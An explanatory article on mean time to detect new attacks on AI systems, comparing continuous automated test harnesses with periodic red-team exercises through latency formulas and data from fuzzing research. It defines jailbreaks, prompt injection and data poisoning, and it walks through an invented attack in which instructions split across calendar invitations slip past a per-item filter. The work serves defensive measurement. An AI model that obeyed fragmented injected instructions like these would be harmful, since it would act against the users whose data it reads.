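# Mean time to detect new attacks on AI systems, and whether continuous testing shortens it

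## What is mean time to detect, and how does it apply to AI systems?

Mean time to detect (MTTD) is the average time between the start of an attack or other fault and when the defender notices it. The measure comes from running computer networks, where the problem is usually an intruder or a failed service. Attacks on AI systems are different because they consist of ordinary sentences and take new forms from time to time. Some developers look for these attacks with daily automated tests, while others bring in a team of testers once a quarter. Whether daily tests shorten the time to detect a new attack depends partly on what that time includes.

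### The formula and its origin

The security vendor Rapid7 (2015) gives the usual formula in a blog post on security metrics. For each incident, subtract the time of occurrence from the time of detection; then add up the differences and divide by the number of incidents:

MTTD = [(d₁ − s₁) + (d₂ − s₂) + … + (dₙ − sₙ)] / n

Here s is the time an incident starts, d is the time it is detected, and n is the number of incidents. The difference d − s is the incident's detection latency.

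Three incidents from a sample table in TechTarget's *mean time to detect (MTTD)*, an explainer for IT staff, show how the mean is calculated. One began at 1:10 p.m. and was detected at 1:55, 45 minutes later. Another began at 1:43 and was detected at 2:25, after 42 minutes. The third began at 9:28 a.m. and was not detected until 4:14 p.m., after 406 minutes. The total is 493 minutes and the mean is about 164, although none of the three detection times is close to that. The median, or middle value, is 45 minutes. Because one slow case can raise the mean so much, many published figures on detection times are medians.

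Mean time to detect has gone by several names. The Center for Internet Security's *The CIS Security Metrics* (2009), a set of twenty standard definitions from a panel of one hundred industry experts, calls it "Mean-Time-To-Incident-Discovery" and lists it under incident management. It has a separate metric for recovery from an incident, and it lists the time to mitigate a vulnerability under vulnerability management. This distinction between incidents and vulnerabilities is important for AI systems.

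*Measurement Guide for Information Security* (Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri, 2024), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines metrics as measures and assessment results that help an organisation track progress, make decisions and improve performance against a set target. One of its examples is the mean time to remediate a vulnerability, which is similar to MTTD. The guide calls for metrics to be replicable and tied to a fixed reference or point in time, and for organisations to match how often they collect data to the rate of change they want to evaluate. Rapid7 similarly advises that a team able to gather data only every two weeks should not report a weekly trend.

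### Dwell time and other neighbouring measures

Infosecurity Magazine's *High-Tech Sector Overtakes Finance as Top Target for Cyber-Attacks, Mandiant Reports* (2026) defines dwell time as the number of days an attacker is present in a compromised environment before detection. For a single intrusion, this is the same interval as detection latency. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, treats dwell time as a high-level benchmark that an organisation can compare with published industry figures, and time to detect as a measure of how well the organisation's own tools and staff perform. A failed attempt has no dwell time because the attacker never got in, though the defender may still have been quick or slow to notice it.

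Time to remediate is how long the defender takes to repair a weakness after detecting an attack. A team can notice an attack within a minute and need a month to fix the weakness. Attack success rate, a common figure in research on AI attacks, is the share of attempts that achieve their aim. It doesn't measure how quickly attacks are detected. A defender may know about an attack that works nine times in ten from its first day, but take a year to notice one that works once in fifty.

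The best-known dwell times come from Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), based on more than 500,000 hours of investigations during 2025, puts the global median at 14 days, up from 11 the year before. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) reports that organisations took about nine days when they found the intrusion themselves. When an outside party had to tell them, the median was 25 days, up from 11 in 2024.

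| Mandiant's investigations | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Median dwell time, all cases | 11 days | 14 days |
| Median dwell time, external notification | 11 days | 25 days |
| Share first detected internally | 43% | 52% |
| Share notified by an outside party | 43% | 34% |

In the remaining 14% of cases in 2025, the attacker told the victim about the breach, as is normal with ransomware. Dwell time has fallen greatly over the longer term. TechTarget's *News brief* gives Mandiant's median as 416 days about fifteen years ago, and attributes the fall to better monitoring and to the spread of attacks, especially ransomware, that attackers reveal quickly because they want to be paid.

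More defenders found the intrusion themselves in 2025 than in 2024, so the latest rise does not prove that they got worse. Mandiant attributes the longer median largely to espionage and to North Korean IT workers, who take jobs at foreign firms under false identities. Both groups had a median dwell time of 122 days, and a change in the mix of attackers was enough to move the overall figure. The sample also consists of organisations that Mandiant investigated, and very few of those breaches involved attacks on AI models. Fourteen days therefore gives a useful sense of scale from ordinary security, but it is a poor baseline for a company that wants to know how fast it notices a new attack on its chatbot.

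### Timing detection in an exercise

After a real intrusion, the defender has to work out when it began, which is sometimes impossible. Mandiant reports an average dwell time of 393 days in cases involving BRICKSTORM, a stealthy backdoor. Standard practice is to keep logs for 90 days, so the record of the first entry is usually gone by the time anyone investigates.

A red team avoids this problem because it knows exactly when it took each action. It is a group that attacks an organisation with the organisation's consent, in the way a real adversary would. Adobe's *A smarter way to measure red team impact*, updated in February 2026, describes measuring time-to-detection from the moment a red-team action should trigger an alert to the moment the alert reaches the incident responders. For example, if the team has gained a foothold on one machine and downloads a second piece of malware, time-to-detection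 runs from the execution of the download command to the first alert that responders can act on. If no alert comes, there is no time to record, and the red team works with the engineers who write detection rules to find out what they failed to log or flag.

Adobe separately measures the time to containment, when responders cut off the attacker's means of control, and the time to eviction, when they have removed every foothold. It also found that results from easy and difficult attacks were hard to compare, so it scores the difficulty of each stage of an attack from 1 to 5. Without these scores, a team whose detection time fell could seem to have improved when the testers had simply chosen easier attacks.

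Adobe's definition relies heavily on the word "should", which assumes that somebody knows in advance which actions ought to raise an alarm. Nobody knows this for a technique that hasn't been seen before, so choosing a start event becomes a separate problem.

### Attacks on AI systems

Most of the AI systems discussed here are built on large language models, programs trained on large amounts of text that take instructions and reply in ordinary language. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safety rules forbid, such as instructions for making a weapon. Prompt injection works through instructions in the text that a model reads. In direct prompt injection, as the trade publication SC Media explains, the attacker enters instructions as a user to override the system prompt, the standing instructions from the developer. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions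 in a document, web page or other source that the model processes for another user, diverting the model from what that user asked for. In data poisoning, the attacker slips examples into the training data so that the finished model has a bias or a hidden backdoor.

Conventional detection tools can look for a signature, a fixed pattern such as the fingerprint of a malicious file or the address of a known hostile server. A jailbreak is written in prose, and an attacker can often reword it and keep its effect. The wording also does not always reveal the purpose. A request for a scene in which a chemist explains her work to an apprentice may come from a novelist or from somebody who wants the chemistry. Ordinary security has the same problem to a lesser degree. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) warns that fixed indicators no longer suffice against attackers who keep changing their tools, and advises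 defenders to watch for departures from normal behaviour. But normal behaviour is easier to describe for a network router than for a general-purpose assistant, whose everyday traffic includes fiction, computer code and questions about almost anything.

The same attack may also succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, because a language model usually picks its words with some randomness. A tester can still measure a stable success rate by repeating the attack many times, so SC Media overstates the problem when it calls reproducible exploit development "impossible using standard methodology". But the number of attempts needed can be large. If an attack works once in twenty attempts, a tester who tries it once has a 95% chance of missing it. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, the tester needs 59 attempts, assuming they are independent. A clean test result is therefore hard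 to interpret without knowing how many attempts the tester made.

A successful attack on an AI system can also be harder to recognise. In Adobe's example, a command runs on a machine, which can log it. A successful jailbreak may leave only a paragraph of text, which a person or a program (the judge) has to read to decide whether it breaks the rules. The attack is detected only when the judge decides that it does, and the judge may be wrong. Repair is also less straightforward. According to SC Media, developers often cannot fix such a weakness without retraining the model or changing the design of the system around it, so the system can stay exposed for a long time even if the attack is detected quickly.

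### Finding a weakness and noticing its use

"Detection" can refer to two activities in AI systems. In discovery by testing, the developer, or someone working for it, attacks the system and finds that a technique works. In detection in use, the developer notices in live traffic that somebody is using the technique. In the 2009 metrics, these activities fall under vulnerability management and incident management respectively, and MTTD is an incident management metric.

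A hypothetical case shows how much the figures can differ. A company releases an assistant on 1 March with a weakness to a certain kind of prompt injection. If its testers find the weakness on 20 March, before any attack, discovery by testing took 19 days. Suppose instead that the testers miss it, an attacker first uses it on 10 April, and monitoring detects the attack on 14 April. Detection in use took four days, but a company that counts from the release would have to report 44 days.

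Testing can even work perfectly without changing the ordinary MTTD. If the developer finds and closes a weakness before anyone exploits it, there is no incident to include in the average. The incident log then contains only the attacks that testers missed, which may well be harder to notice. In conventional software, attackers tend to exploit weaknesses before defenders close them. Kutscher estimates that the mean time to exploit a vulnerability was minus seven days in 2025, meaning that attackers began, on average, a week before the patch came out. In 2018, according to Help Net Security, the mean was 63 days after the patch.

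Developers can organise the testing in two ways. A periodic exercise is a time-limited red-team engagement repeated on a schedule, such as once a quarter. The testers are usually people, who study the system, try out ideas and write up what worked. Kutscher reports that Mandiant's own red teams now include prompt injection in their engagements. A continuous harness is an automated system that generates attacks, runs them against the AI system daily or whenever the system changes, and scores the results with a judge. It differs from a static suite, which is a fixed list of known attacks that a developer reruns to check that old weaknesses have not come back.

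The argument for frequent testing is that AI systems change. A developer may update the model, edit the system prompt or connect a new tool, and any of these can introduce a weakness that the last exercise could not have found. SC Media adds that a model's safety behaviour can degrade as the inputs it receives in use diverge from those it was trained on, and concludes that one-off assessments are not enough. But it recommends "continuous or periodic" testing without choosing between them, and no published study appears to have compared the two directly on time to detect. If a weakness appears the day after a quarterly exercise, the next exercise is about three months away, whereas a daily test harness has its first chance to find the weakness within a day. The harness will still miss it, however often it runs, if it cannot generate the right kind of attack.

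## When does the clock start, and what counts as a new technique?

Outside a planned exercise, a defender who encounters an attack technique for the first time can measure detection time from at least five start dates and to three end dates, and these dates can be months apart. Someone also has to decide whether each attack is new or a rewording of an old one, which affects how many cases are included in the average.

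### Start events

The following attack is invented. A company runs an assistant that can read its users' calendars. An attacker sends a user several meeting invitations, each with a harmless-looking fragment of an instruction in it. When the user asks for a summary of the week, the assistant reads the fragments together and carries out the whole instruction. A filter that checks one invitation at a time finds nothing wrong. This is a form of indirect prompt injection, and its history takes up the first four months of a year:

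| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 January | A researcher devises the attack while studying another company's assistant |
| 2 February | The company releases the version that reads calendars, which is vulnerable |
| 2 March | The researcher publishes the attack |
| 9 March | An attacker first tries it on the company's assistant, and fails |
| 16 March | The attack first succeeds |
| 20 March | An automatic filter flags one of the conversations |
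| 3 April | An analyst sees that several odd conversations share a mechanism new to the team |
| 24 April | Engineers reproduce the attack and enter it in the company's catalogue |

The company could start the clock at the release on 2 February. Its testers could have found the weakness on any day after that, and the company can often work out later which release introduced it by running the attack against older versions. The date someone devised the attack is harder to learn, because often only the inventor knows it. Here it also falls three weeks before the release, when the company had nothing to defend. The publication date is easy to find, and it suits a company that wants to know how fast it reacts to public research. But attackers may share a technique in private long before anyone publishes it.

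To date the first attempt and the first success, an analyst has to search the company's old traffic logs for a technique the team has only just learned to recognise, and a judge has to decide which replies broke the rules. Both dates are provisional. If somebody later finds a successful attack from 6 March, the latency from first success grows by ten days, even though the date the company noticed the attack hasn't changed.

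The nearest thing to a standard set of start events comes from ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduces a maturity level for each technique. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in a research setting, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" if a real attacker has used it in an incident. A company could count from the date a technique reached any of these levels. But the levels describe events anywhere in the world, so they don't give the date of the company's own release or of the first attempt on its own assistant.

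### Stop events

The earliest the clock can stop is at the first flag. Adobe's measure for ordinary intrusions ends there, which works because engineers wrote the alert for a particular action. With a new technique, the flag may be a coincidence. A suspicious link in one of the invitations could have triggered the filter on 20 March, and a reviewer could have closed the case as spam.

A log entry is weaker evidence still. MITRE gives an example in its design paper for ATT&CK, the older catalogue of attacks on ordinary networks on which it modelled ATLAS. Administrators run ipconfig, a Windows command that displays network settings, to repair connections, but intruders also run it to learn about the network they have entered. MITRE suggests that recording each use may be enough, because an alert every time would be excessive. A company with such records can hold evidence of an attack from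 the first day without noticing the attack.

On 3 April a person recognises a new mechanism. This is closest to what most people would mean by detecting a new technique, since the company can now search for it on purpose. But two analysts might disagree by a week about when suspicion became recognition, and the accuracy of the date depends on the notes they kept.

A reproduced and catalogued finding is firmer, because other people can check it. But the interval then includes work done after detection and, with a public catalogue, the wait for the next release. MITRE updates ATT&CK twice a year (MITRE, *Frequently Asked Questions*), while ATLAS has moved to monthly releases (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*). A technique that just misses a release could therefore wait six months to enter ATT&CK but one month to enter ATLAS.

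MITRE can also work faster than its regular schedule. On 9 February 2026, MITRE (2026) issued a report on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that acts across a user's systems without continuous supervision. The report maps four incidents to ATLAS techniques, 6 to 15 days after they occurred between 25 January and 3 February. All four were findings by security researchers, so the delay runs from a researcher's finding to a catalogue entry. It doesn't measure how long a real attack would have gone unnoticed.

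### One history, fifteen latencies

Each start event can go with each stop event. For the invitation attack, the latencies in days are:

| Start | First flag (20 March) | Recognition (3 April) | Catalogued (24 April) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devised (12 January) | 67 | 81 | 102 |
| Vulnerable (2 February) | 46 | 60 | 81 |
| Published (2 March) | 18 | 32 | 53 |
| First tried (9 March) | 11 | 25 | 46 |
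| First succeeded (16 March) | 4 | 18 | 39 |

The company could truthfully report that it detected the attack in 4 days or in 102. It also took 46 days to get from the release to the first flag, and 46 days from the first attempt to the catalogue entry, so two companies could both publish a figure of 46 days and have measured different parts of the process.

The best pair of start and stop points depends on what the company wants to evaluate. For a testing programme, it makes sense to start the clock on the date the system became vulnerable, since testers don't need to wait for an attacker. For monitoring of live traffic, it makes sense to start at the first attempt or the first success, because before then there was nothing in the traffic to notice. Recognition is a reasonable stop for both. If a company times its testing from the release and its monitoring from the first success, comparing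 the two figures will make the testing look slow.

### Negative latency

Suppose instead that the company's testers find the invitation attack on 24 February. The latency is 22 days counted from the release, minus 6 days from publication, minus 13 from the first attempt, and minus 20 from the first success. A negative latency means the defender found the technique before the start event.

The figure of minus 20 arises only if the company left the weakness open, so that the attack still succeeded on 16 March. If the engineers had closed it by early March, the average would have excluded the case, as it does any prevented incident. Counting from the release avoids this problem, and counting from the first attempt avoids part of it, provided the company can recognise failed attempts in its logs.

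Averaging negative latencies with positive ones can also hide slow detection. Suppose a company records latencies of −90, 10, 20 and 40 days for four techniques, counted from the first successful attack. Three of the attacks ran unnoticed for between 10 and 40 days, and discovering the other technique early did not help the people those three harmed. Yet the mean is −5 days, which suggests that the company is slightly ahead of its attackers.

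One remedy is to count every negative latency as zero. The mean is then 17.5 days, which is the average time an attack succeeded without anyone noticing. Reporting two figures is usually clearer. Here, the testers found one technique in four before any attacker had used it, and the other three took 23 days on average to detect. Mandiant's negative mean time to exploit is also a single average, so it doesn't show what share of vulnerabilities attackers exploited before a patch came out.

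### How three catalogues divide attacks

An average also needs a rule for what counts as one technique. Three public catalogues are the obvious places to look for one.

ATLAS has the same structure as ATT&CK. A tactic is the attacker's goal, such as stealing credentials. A technique is a way to achieve it, and a sub-technique is a more specific way. The lowest level, the procedure, is exactly how a particular attacker carried out the technique. According to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, the May 2026 release has 16 tactics and about 101 techniques, or about 170 with sub-techniques. Fourteen tactics come from ATT&CK. The other two, gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it, are specific to AI.

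The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes the Top 10 for LLM Applications. OWASP (2026) dates the current edition to August 2026. Its ten entries are risks rather than techniques. As SC Media lists them, they run from prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency to improper output handling. Excessive agency, for example, is a flaw in a system's design that an attacker may or may not exploit. The entries are also very broad. According to the security vendor Invicti, the single entry for prompt injection covers both instructions hidden in images, audio and video and instructions that an attacker writes into an assistant's long-term memory.

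NIST published its taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2), in March 2025 and planned to update it every year, but no later edition seems to have appeared. The taxonomy (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For generative AI, it sorts attacks first by goal: making the system unavailable, corrupting its output, extracting private information, or getting round restrictions on its use. One technique can serve several goals, so prompt injection appears under all four. The index for generative AI has 20 entries but only 13 different attacks, so counting entries would count some techniques more than once.

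| Catalogue | Current version | What one entry is | Where the invitation attack belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | May 2026 or a later monthly release | A technique or sub-technique | Indirect prompt injection |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | August 2026 | A risk | Prompt injection |
| NIST AI 100-2 | March 2025 | An attack, listed under each goal it can serve | Indirect prompt injection, under three goals |

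The invitation attack is not new by the standard of the three catalogues, since each already has an entry that covers it, but the company's filter missed it and its analysts had never seen anything like it. The catalogues provide a very useful common vocabulary, but their categories are too broad to settle whether a defender has met a new technique.

The categories also change. In 2020 MITRE added sub-techniques to ATT&CK because some techniques had become very broad and others very narrow. The security vendor Tripwire counted 156 techniques and 272 sub-techniques after the change, and explained that some old techniques had become sub-techniques, merged with others or been dropped. In April 2026 MITRE split ATT&CK's defence evasion tactic in two, according to its *Updates* (2026). ATLAS had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques in September 2025, so its total grew by about half in eight months.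 Some of that growth will be new attacks, and some will be older attacks that MITRE had not yet documented. In the September release MITRE also renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" as "AI Agent Tool Invocation", so a team that matched techniques by name might have counted an old attack as new.

### Classes and variants

A technique class is a group of attacks that work by the same mechanism, and a variant is a modified attack within a known class. The invitation attack works because the assistant joins fragments that the filter reads separately. An attacker who translates the fragments into French, or uses five invitations instead of three, has made a variant.

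In practice the line is often harder to draw. A workable test is to count an attack as new if the defence that stops the known attack would not stop it. A filter that reads each invitation separately catches an ordinary injection but misses the fragments, so the invitation attack is a new class for this company. A filter that reads the whole calendar at once would probably catch both the French version and the original. Because the result depends on the company's own defences, the test works well for following one company over time but less well for comparing two.

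The choice has a large effect on the average. Suppose the team recognises two new classes in a quarter. The invitation attack took 60 days from release to recognition and the other took 40, so the mean is 50 days. In the same quarter, the filters catch 18 reworded versions of attacks that the team already knew, each within a day. If the team counts all 20 as new techniques, the mean becomes:

(60 + 40 + 18 × 1) / 20 = 5.9 days

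The team has not become any faster at noticing a new class. A continuous harness makes the problem worse because it can produce thousands of variants. With 998 variants instead of 18, the mean is about 1.1 days. A company that replaced its quarterly exercise with a nightly harness could therefore report that its detection time had fallen from 50 days to about one, when it had only added easy cases to the average.

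Classes that are too broad cause the opposite problem. If all prompt injection counts as one technique, every defender detected it years ago and there is no new detection time to measure. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that practitioners have ranked it first for three years in a row. A company that counted each OWASP entry as one technique would have had no new prompt injection technique to report in those three years.

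Catching one variant also doesn't mean that the defender can catch the class. In the ipconfig example, MITRE points out that an intruder can get the same details through a different command, which a record of ipconfig alone would miss. MITRE considers it unrealistic to expect a defender to cover every procedure for a technique, since nobody can know them all in advance. A company that says it has detected a class should therefore say whether it recognised the mechanism or only blocked one example.

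### New to the world or new to the defender

On 3 April the invitation attack was new to the company's analysts, but it had been public for a month. MITRE's OpenClaw report similarly describes "seven new techniques unique to OpenClaw" that were new only to that system. The report adds that all the techniques were fairly mature, because someone had already demonstrated or used them elsewhere.

It is much harder to show that a technique is new to the world than to show that it isn't, which takes only one earlier account. MITRE builds ATT&CK mainly from public reports of threats and incidents, and CyberDefenders says every ATLAS technique is based on published research or a documented incident. A technique missing from both may still have been in private use for months. A company can usually claim no more than that a technique was "not previously published, as far as we could find."

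The two kinds of novelty also call for different work. If a technique is public, a company can shorten its latency by reading the research and adding the attack to its tests. It can do this with a nightly harness, or with a quarterly exercise if somebody is willing to run one extra test between exercises. If nobody has published the technique, the testers have to invent it themselves. A harness that starts with a large collection of published attacks may do very well on public techniques and find no unpublished ones, and a single average would hide the difference.

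### What a published figure should state

To meet NIST's demand for replicable metrics, a published figure on the detection of new attacks needs at least five pieces of information:

- The start event, and how the company established its date.
- The stop event. If this is recognition, the company should say who decides that a technique is new and what they write down at the time.
- The unit of novelty: whether the figure counts classes or variants, by what rule or which version of which catalogue, and whether "new" means new to the world or new to this defender.
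- The version of the system, including the model, the system prompt, the connected tools and the filters, since a change to any of them can open or close a weakness.
- The observation window: which dates the figure covers, when the company read the data, and how many techniques were still undetected then, where it knows of any. A study that follows each technique for only 90 days cannot record a latency of 102.

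The invented company could meet this standard in three sentences: "Between 1 January and 30 June we recognised two technique classes that were new to us, 40 and 60 days after we released the versions vulnerable to them. We count an attack as a new class if our existing filters could not have stopped it. We read the data on 30 September, and the configuration of each version is in the appendix."

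## How much delay does the testing schedule cause?

The wait for the next test is only part of the delay. That test can miss the weakness, and once a test finds it, somebody still has to report the result. A short formula combines these delays.

### The formula

Suppose the clock starts when a system becomes vulnerable to a technique, either because a release introduced the weakness or because somebody devised a new attack on a system already in use. It stops when a report reaches someone who can act on it. The technique appears at a random moment, tests come every T days, and each test finds the technique with probability p, whatever happened in earlier tests. Reporting takes d days. Then:

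Expected latency = T(1/p − 1/2) + d

If tests run every T days, the wait for the first test averages T/2, because the technique is equally likely to appear at any point between two tests. If each test has probability p of detecting the technique, the first detection takes 1/p tests on average, which is 1.25 tests when p is 80% and 20 tests when p is 5%. Each test after the first adds T days, so the average total delay is T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2).

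The last term, d, is the time from the successful test to a usable report. Human testers need this time to write up what they did. When a harness runs the tests, an analyst has to check that the judge was right and that the hit is more than a variant of something the team already knows.

### A quarterly exercise and a daily harness

All inputs in this example are illustrative. The exercise is good at finding techniques, but it is run rarely and its results are slow to arrive. The harness misses a given technique on 19 days out of 20.

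| | Quarterly exercise | Daily harness |
|---|---|---|
| Interval between tests (T) | 91 days | 1 day |
| Per-run detection probability (p) | 80% | 5% |
| Reporting time (d) | 14 days | 3 days |
| Average wait for the first test | 45.5 days | 0.5 days |
| Average delay from missed tests | 22.75 days | 19 days |
| Expected latency | 82.25 days | 22.5 days |

The harness is almost 60 days faster. Even an exercise that never missed anything would take 59.5 days on average, because of the wait for it to begin and the two weeks of reporting. The original quarterly exercise, which finds four techniques in five, takes 82.25 days on average. The harness takes equally long when 1/p − 1/2 + 3 = 82.25, which gives a p of about 1.25% a day, or about 80 nights on average to find a technique.

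But the harness in this comparison also has a higher chance of finding the technique. At 5% a day, that chance is 99% within 91 days, against 80% for the exercise. Giving both the same 80% chance over the quarter isolates the effect of the schedule. This requires a p of about 1.75% a day for the harness, and its expected latency is then 59.5 days. That is still 23 days shorter than the exercise's, but 11 of those days come from faster reporting and only 12 from testing every day. A company with a quarterly exercise could save almost as much time by getting its findings to the engineers in three days instead of 14 as it could by testing every day.

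### When tests keep missing the same things

The formula treats each test as an independent chance of detecting an attack, which is often wrong. The clearest exception is a static suite, which will miss any technique that isn't on its list no matter how often it runs. Repetition does help with an attack that is on the list but only works occasionally, since each run is another attempt.

A harness that generates new attacks falls somewhere between a static suite and a series of independent tests. Suppose that each day it has a 9.9% chance of finding any given technique in the easier half and a 0.1% chance of finding any given technique in the harder half. The average is still 5%, but the easier techniques take about 10 runs each to find and the harder ones about 1,000, so the expected latency is 508 days. A company that put the average hit rate into the formula would get 22.5 days.

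The results after one quarter would not reveal the problem. By then the harness would have found nearly all the easy techniques and about 9% of the hard ones, or 54% of the total. It would have taken about 15 days on average to find those, which looks better than the 22.5 days for the harness with a uniform 5% chance.

Human exercises can have the same fault, especially if the same people return each quarter with the same habits. If they always miss the same fifth of techniques, they find everything else at the first exercise, and the average latency of what they find is 59.5 days. With independent misses, the average was 82 days, but the team eventually found everything. The 59.5-day average is lower because it excludes the techniques the team never finds. Bringing in different testers occasionally should make the misses vary more between exercises.

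### Reach

A method's reach is the share of technique classes it could find if it ran indefinitely. Suppose the harness has a reach of 60% and the original 5% chance per day of finding each class within that reach. Ignoring reporting time, it finds about 59% of all classes within 91 days of their appearance. If human testers have a reach of 100%, the quarterly exercise finds 80%.

Even so, the average detection latency for what the harness finds is 22.5 days, compared with 82 for the exercise. A simple average leaves out the 40% of classes that the harness cannot detect, because they never get a detection date. A company that compared only the averages would choose the harness and leave those classes undetected indefinitely.

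Complete human reach is a generous assumption. A team may have nobody who knows how to attack a model through images, or nobody who reads the language in which an attack works. The comparison changes as human reach falls:

| Method | Found within 91 days | Found within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise, human reach 100% | 80% | 99.8% |
| Exercise, human reach 90% | 72% | 90% |
| Exercise, human reach 75% | 60% | 75% |
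| Exercise, human reach 60% | 48% | 60% |
| Exercise, human reach 50% | 40% | 50% |
| Harness, reach 60% | 59% | 60% |

Within one quarter, the harness finds more classes than the exercise if human reach is below about 74%. Over a year, it finds more only if human reach is below 60%, because four exercises give the testers several chances to find everything they are able to find. Determining which case is realistic requires measuring how human and automated testers differ in practice.

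A company can also use both the harness and the exercises. If human testers can find every class, the harness finds 60% of classes in about 22 days and the exercises find the other 40% in about 82, so the average over all classes is at most 46 days. That is more than a month faster than the exercises alone.

### Testing when the system changes

Weaknesses that arrive with a release do not have to appear at a random moment in the testing schedule, since the company chooses both dates. The expected latencies for the original exercise and harness are:

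| When the release happens | Quarterly exercise | Daily harness |
|---|---|---|
| Just before a test | 37 days | 22 days |
| At a random moment | 82 days | 22.5 days |
| Just after a test | 128 days | 23 days |

Timing hardly affects the delay with the harness, but it can add 91 days to the delay with the exercise. The delay is longest when a company holds its exercise in the last week of each quarter and releases a new version in the first week of the next. Such a company could cut the delay by 91 days by rescheduling, without paying for more testing. Better still, it could test the new version before release, when a successful attack harms nobody.

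A quarterly exercise can test only one release per quarter. If the company edits its system prompt every week, the other dozen versions go out without a human test, and the practical way to cover them is to run an automated test at each change. Google's CIFuzz does this for ordinary software whenever a developer submits a change. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) reports that it rebuilds the program each time and typically tests it for 10 minutes.

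One short run per change is not enough if the run usually misses. With a change every 30 days and a 5% chance of detection per run, the expected latency is 573 days. Doing 59 independent runs at each change would raise the chance to 95%, as in the earlier example of repeated attempts. Tests that run only after changes also don't cover attacks invented while the system stays the same. The company needs regularly scheduled tests for those attacks, and for changes that a supplier makes to a model or tool without telling its customers.

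Testing the changed part doesn't guarantee quick detection either. *Does Programming Language Matter?* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2026) compared automated tests of 559 software projects. Tests tended to run more of the newly changed code in Go and Python projects, yet bugs in those projects took longer to detect than bugs in C, C++, Java and Rust projects. Because the comparison is between languages, it does not show that testing changed code slows detection, but tests can evidently run code without triggering its bugs.

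### Delays in ordinary software

These tests use fuzzing, an automated method that feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes and other faults. Google's OSS-Fuzz, a free service launched in 2016, fuzzes more than 1,300 open-source projects, by default at least once a day. It is a useful comparison for a daily harness because researchers have used its public bug reports to measure the delays.

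Ding and Le Goues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, analysed 23,907 bugs from 316 projects. When OSS-Fuzz finds a bug, it searches the project's history for the range of code changes that introduced the bug. They measured the time from the end of that range to OSS-Fuzz's report, and the median was 5 days. If each day were an independent test with the same chance of success, that would imply a p of about 13%.

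The median time to detection was 34 days for flaky bugs, which the same input does not reliably reproduce, and 4 days for the rest. The implied p is about 2% for flaky bugs, compared with about 16% for the rest. Flaky bugs are the nearest equivalent to a jailbreak that works only on some attempts. The real gap may be wider, because OSS-Fuzz usually ignores a flaky bug unless it appears very often.

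The median delay also differed widely between kinds of bug, at 1.8 days for memory leaks and 32 days for timeouts, even after Ding and Le Goues excluded flaky bugs. They describe the delays as exponentially distributed, which is what a constant p would produce. But the significance value they report is so small that it would normally be a reason to reject the exponential fit, and the spread between kinds of bug also suggests a mixture of easy and hard cases.

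*What Happens When We Fuzz?* (Keller, Meyers and Meneely, 2023) reports a very different figure for the same service, a median of 324 days from a bug's introduction to its repair. It dates each bug from the change that probably introduced the faulty code. Repair accounts for little of the delay, since developers took a median of 2 days to fix a bug after OSS-Fuzz detected it. Counting from the bug's introduction matters much more, because 47% of the traced bugs were older than the project's use of OSS-Fuzz and so had existed for months or years before the first test. The tracing is uncertain, and it succeeded for only about 8,000 of the 44,102 reports.

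Keller and colleagues also compared their result with Li and Paxson (2017), who found a typical lifespan of 438 days for security bugs. The equivalent figure for OSS-Fuzz bugs was 303.5 days. The difference favours continuous testing, but the projects and kinds of bug differed, and the OSS-Fuzz sample contains only bugs that a fuzzer could find.

When a project joins OSS-Fuzz, the first sessions uncover a backlog of old bugs. Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2025) examined about 1.12 million sessions from 878 projects in *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*. OSS-Fuzz found a bug in 36% of projects in the first session. The share fell to 20% in the second session and below 5% by the 26th, then settled at a median of 2.19%. A company that starts running a harness can expect a similar pattern. Its first few weeks may turn up weaknesses that are a year old, which would raise its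 mean time to detect, counted from release, even though its testing has improved.

Once continuous fuzzing has worked through the backlog of older bugs, most of the bugs it finds are recent. *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (2025) reports Zhu and Böhme's finding that about 77% of the new bugs OSS-Fuzz found came from recent changes. *Raise or Check?* (2026) takes this as a sign that continuous fuzzing is particularly effective against newly introduced faults. That may well be true, but the figure doesn't show how many new faults OSS-Fuzz missed.

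### Bugs that years of testing missed

In December 2024, a researcher at GitHub found 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, a program for playing media files that OSS-Fuzz had been testing for seven years. According to GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*, the likely reason is that the project had only two active fuzzers, which exercised about 19% of the code. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had 139 fuzzers. Running GStreamer's two fuzzers for longer would not have found bugs in code they never ran.

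Other bugs are out of reach because of how fuzzers work. One bug in libxml2, a library for reading XML, needs an input larger than 2 gigabytes, but a popular fuzzer stops at 1 megabyte. A demonstration of another bug took 12 hours to run, but fuzzers typically allow each input a few milliseconds. InfoQ's *AI-Enabled Security Researchers Discover How a Crafted Video Can Provide Attackers Access* (2026) reports a critical flaw that survived for sixteen years in FFmpeg, a program for processing video and audio, despite extensive automated testing.

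Test coverage can also shrink while the tests keep running. In the mbedtls project, Shirai and colleagues found that the code grew steadily while the number of lines the fuzzers exercised hardly changed, so the tested share fell year after year. The same would happen to a company that kept adding tools to its assistant but never updated the test harness to attack through them, even though its dashboard would still show a successful run every night.

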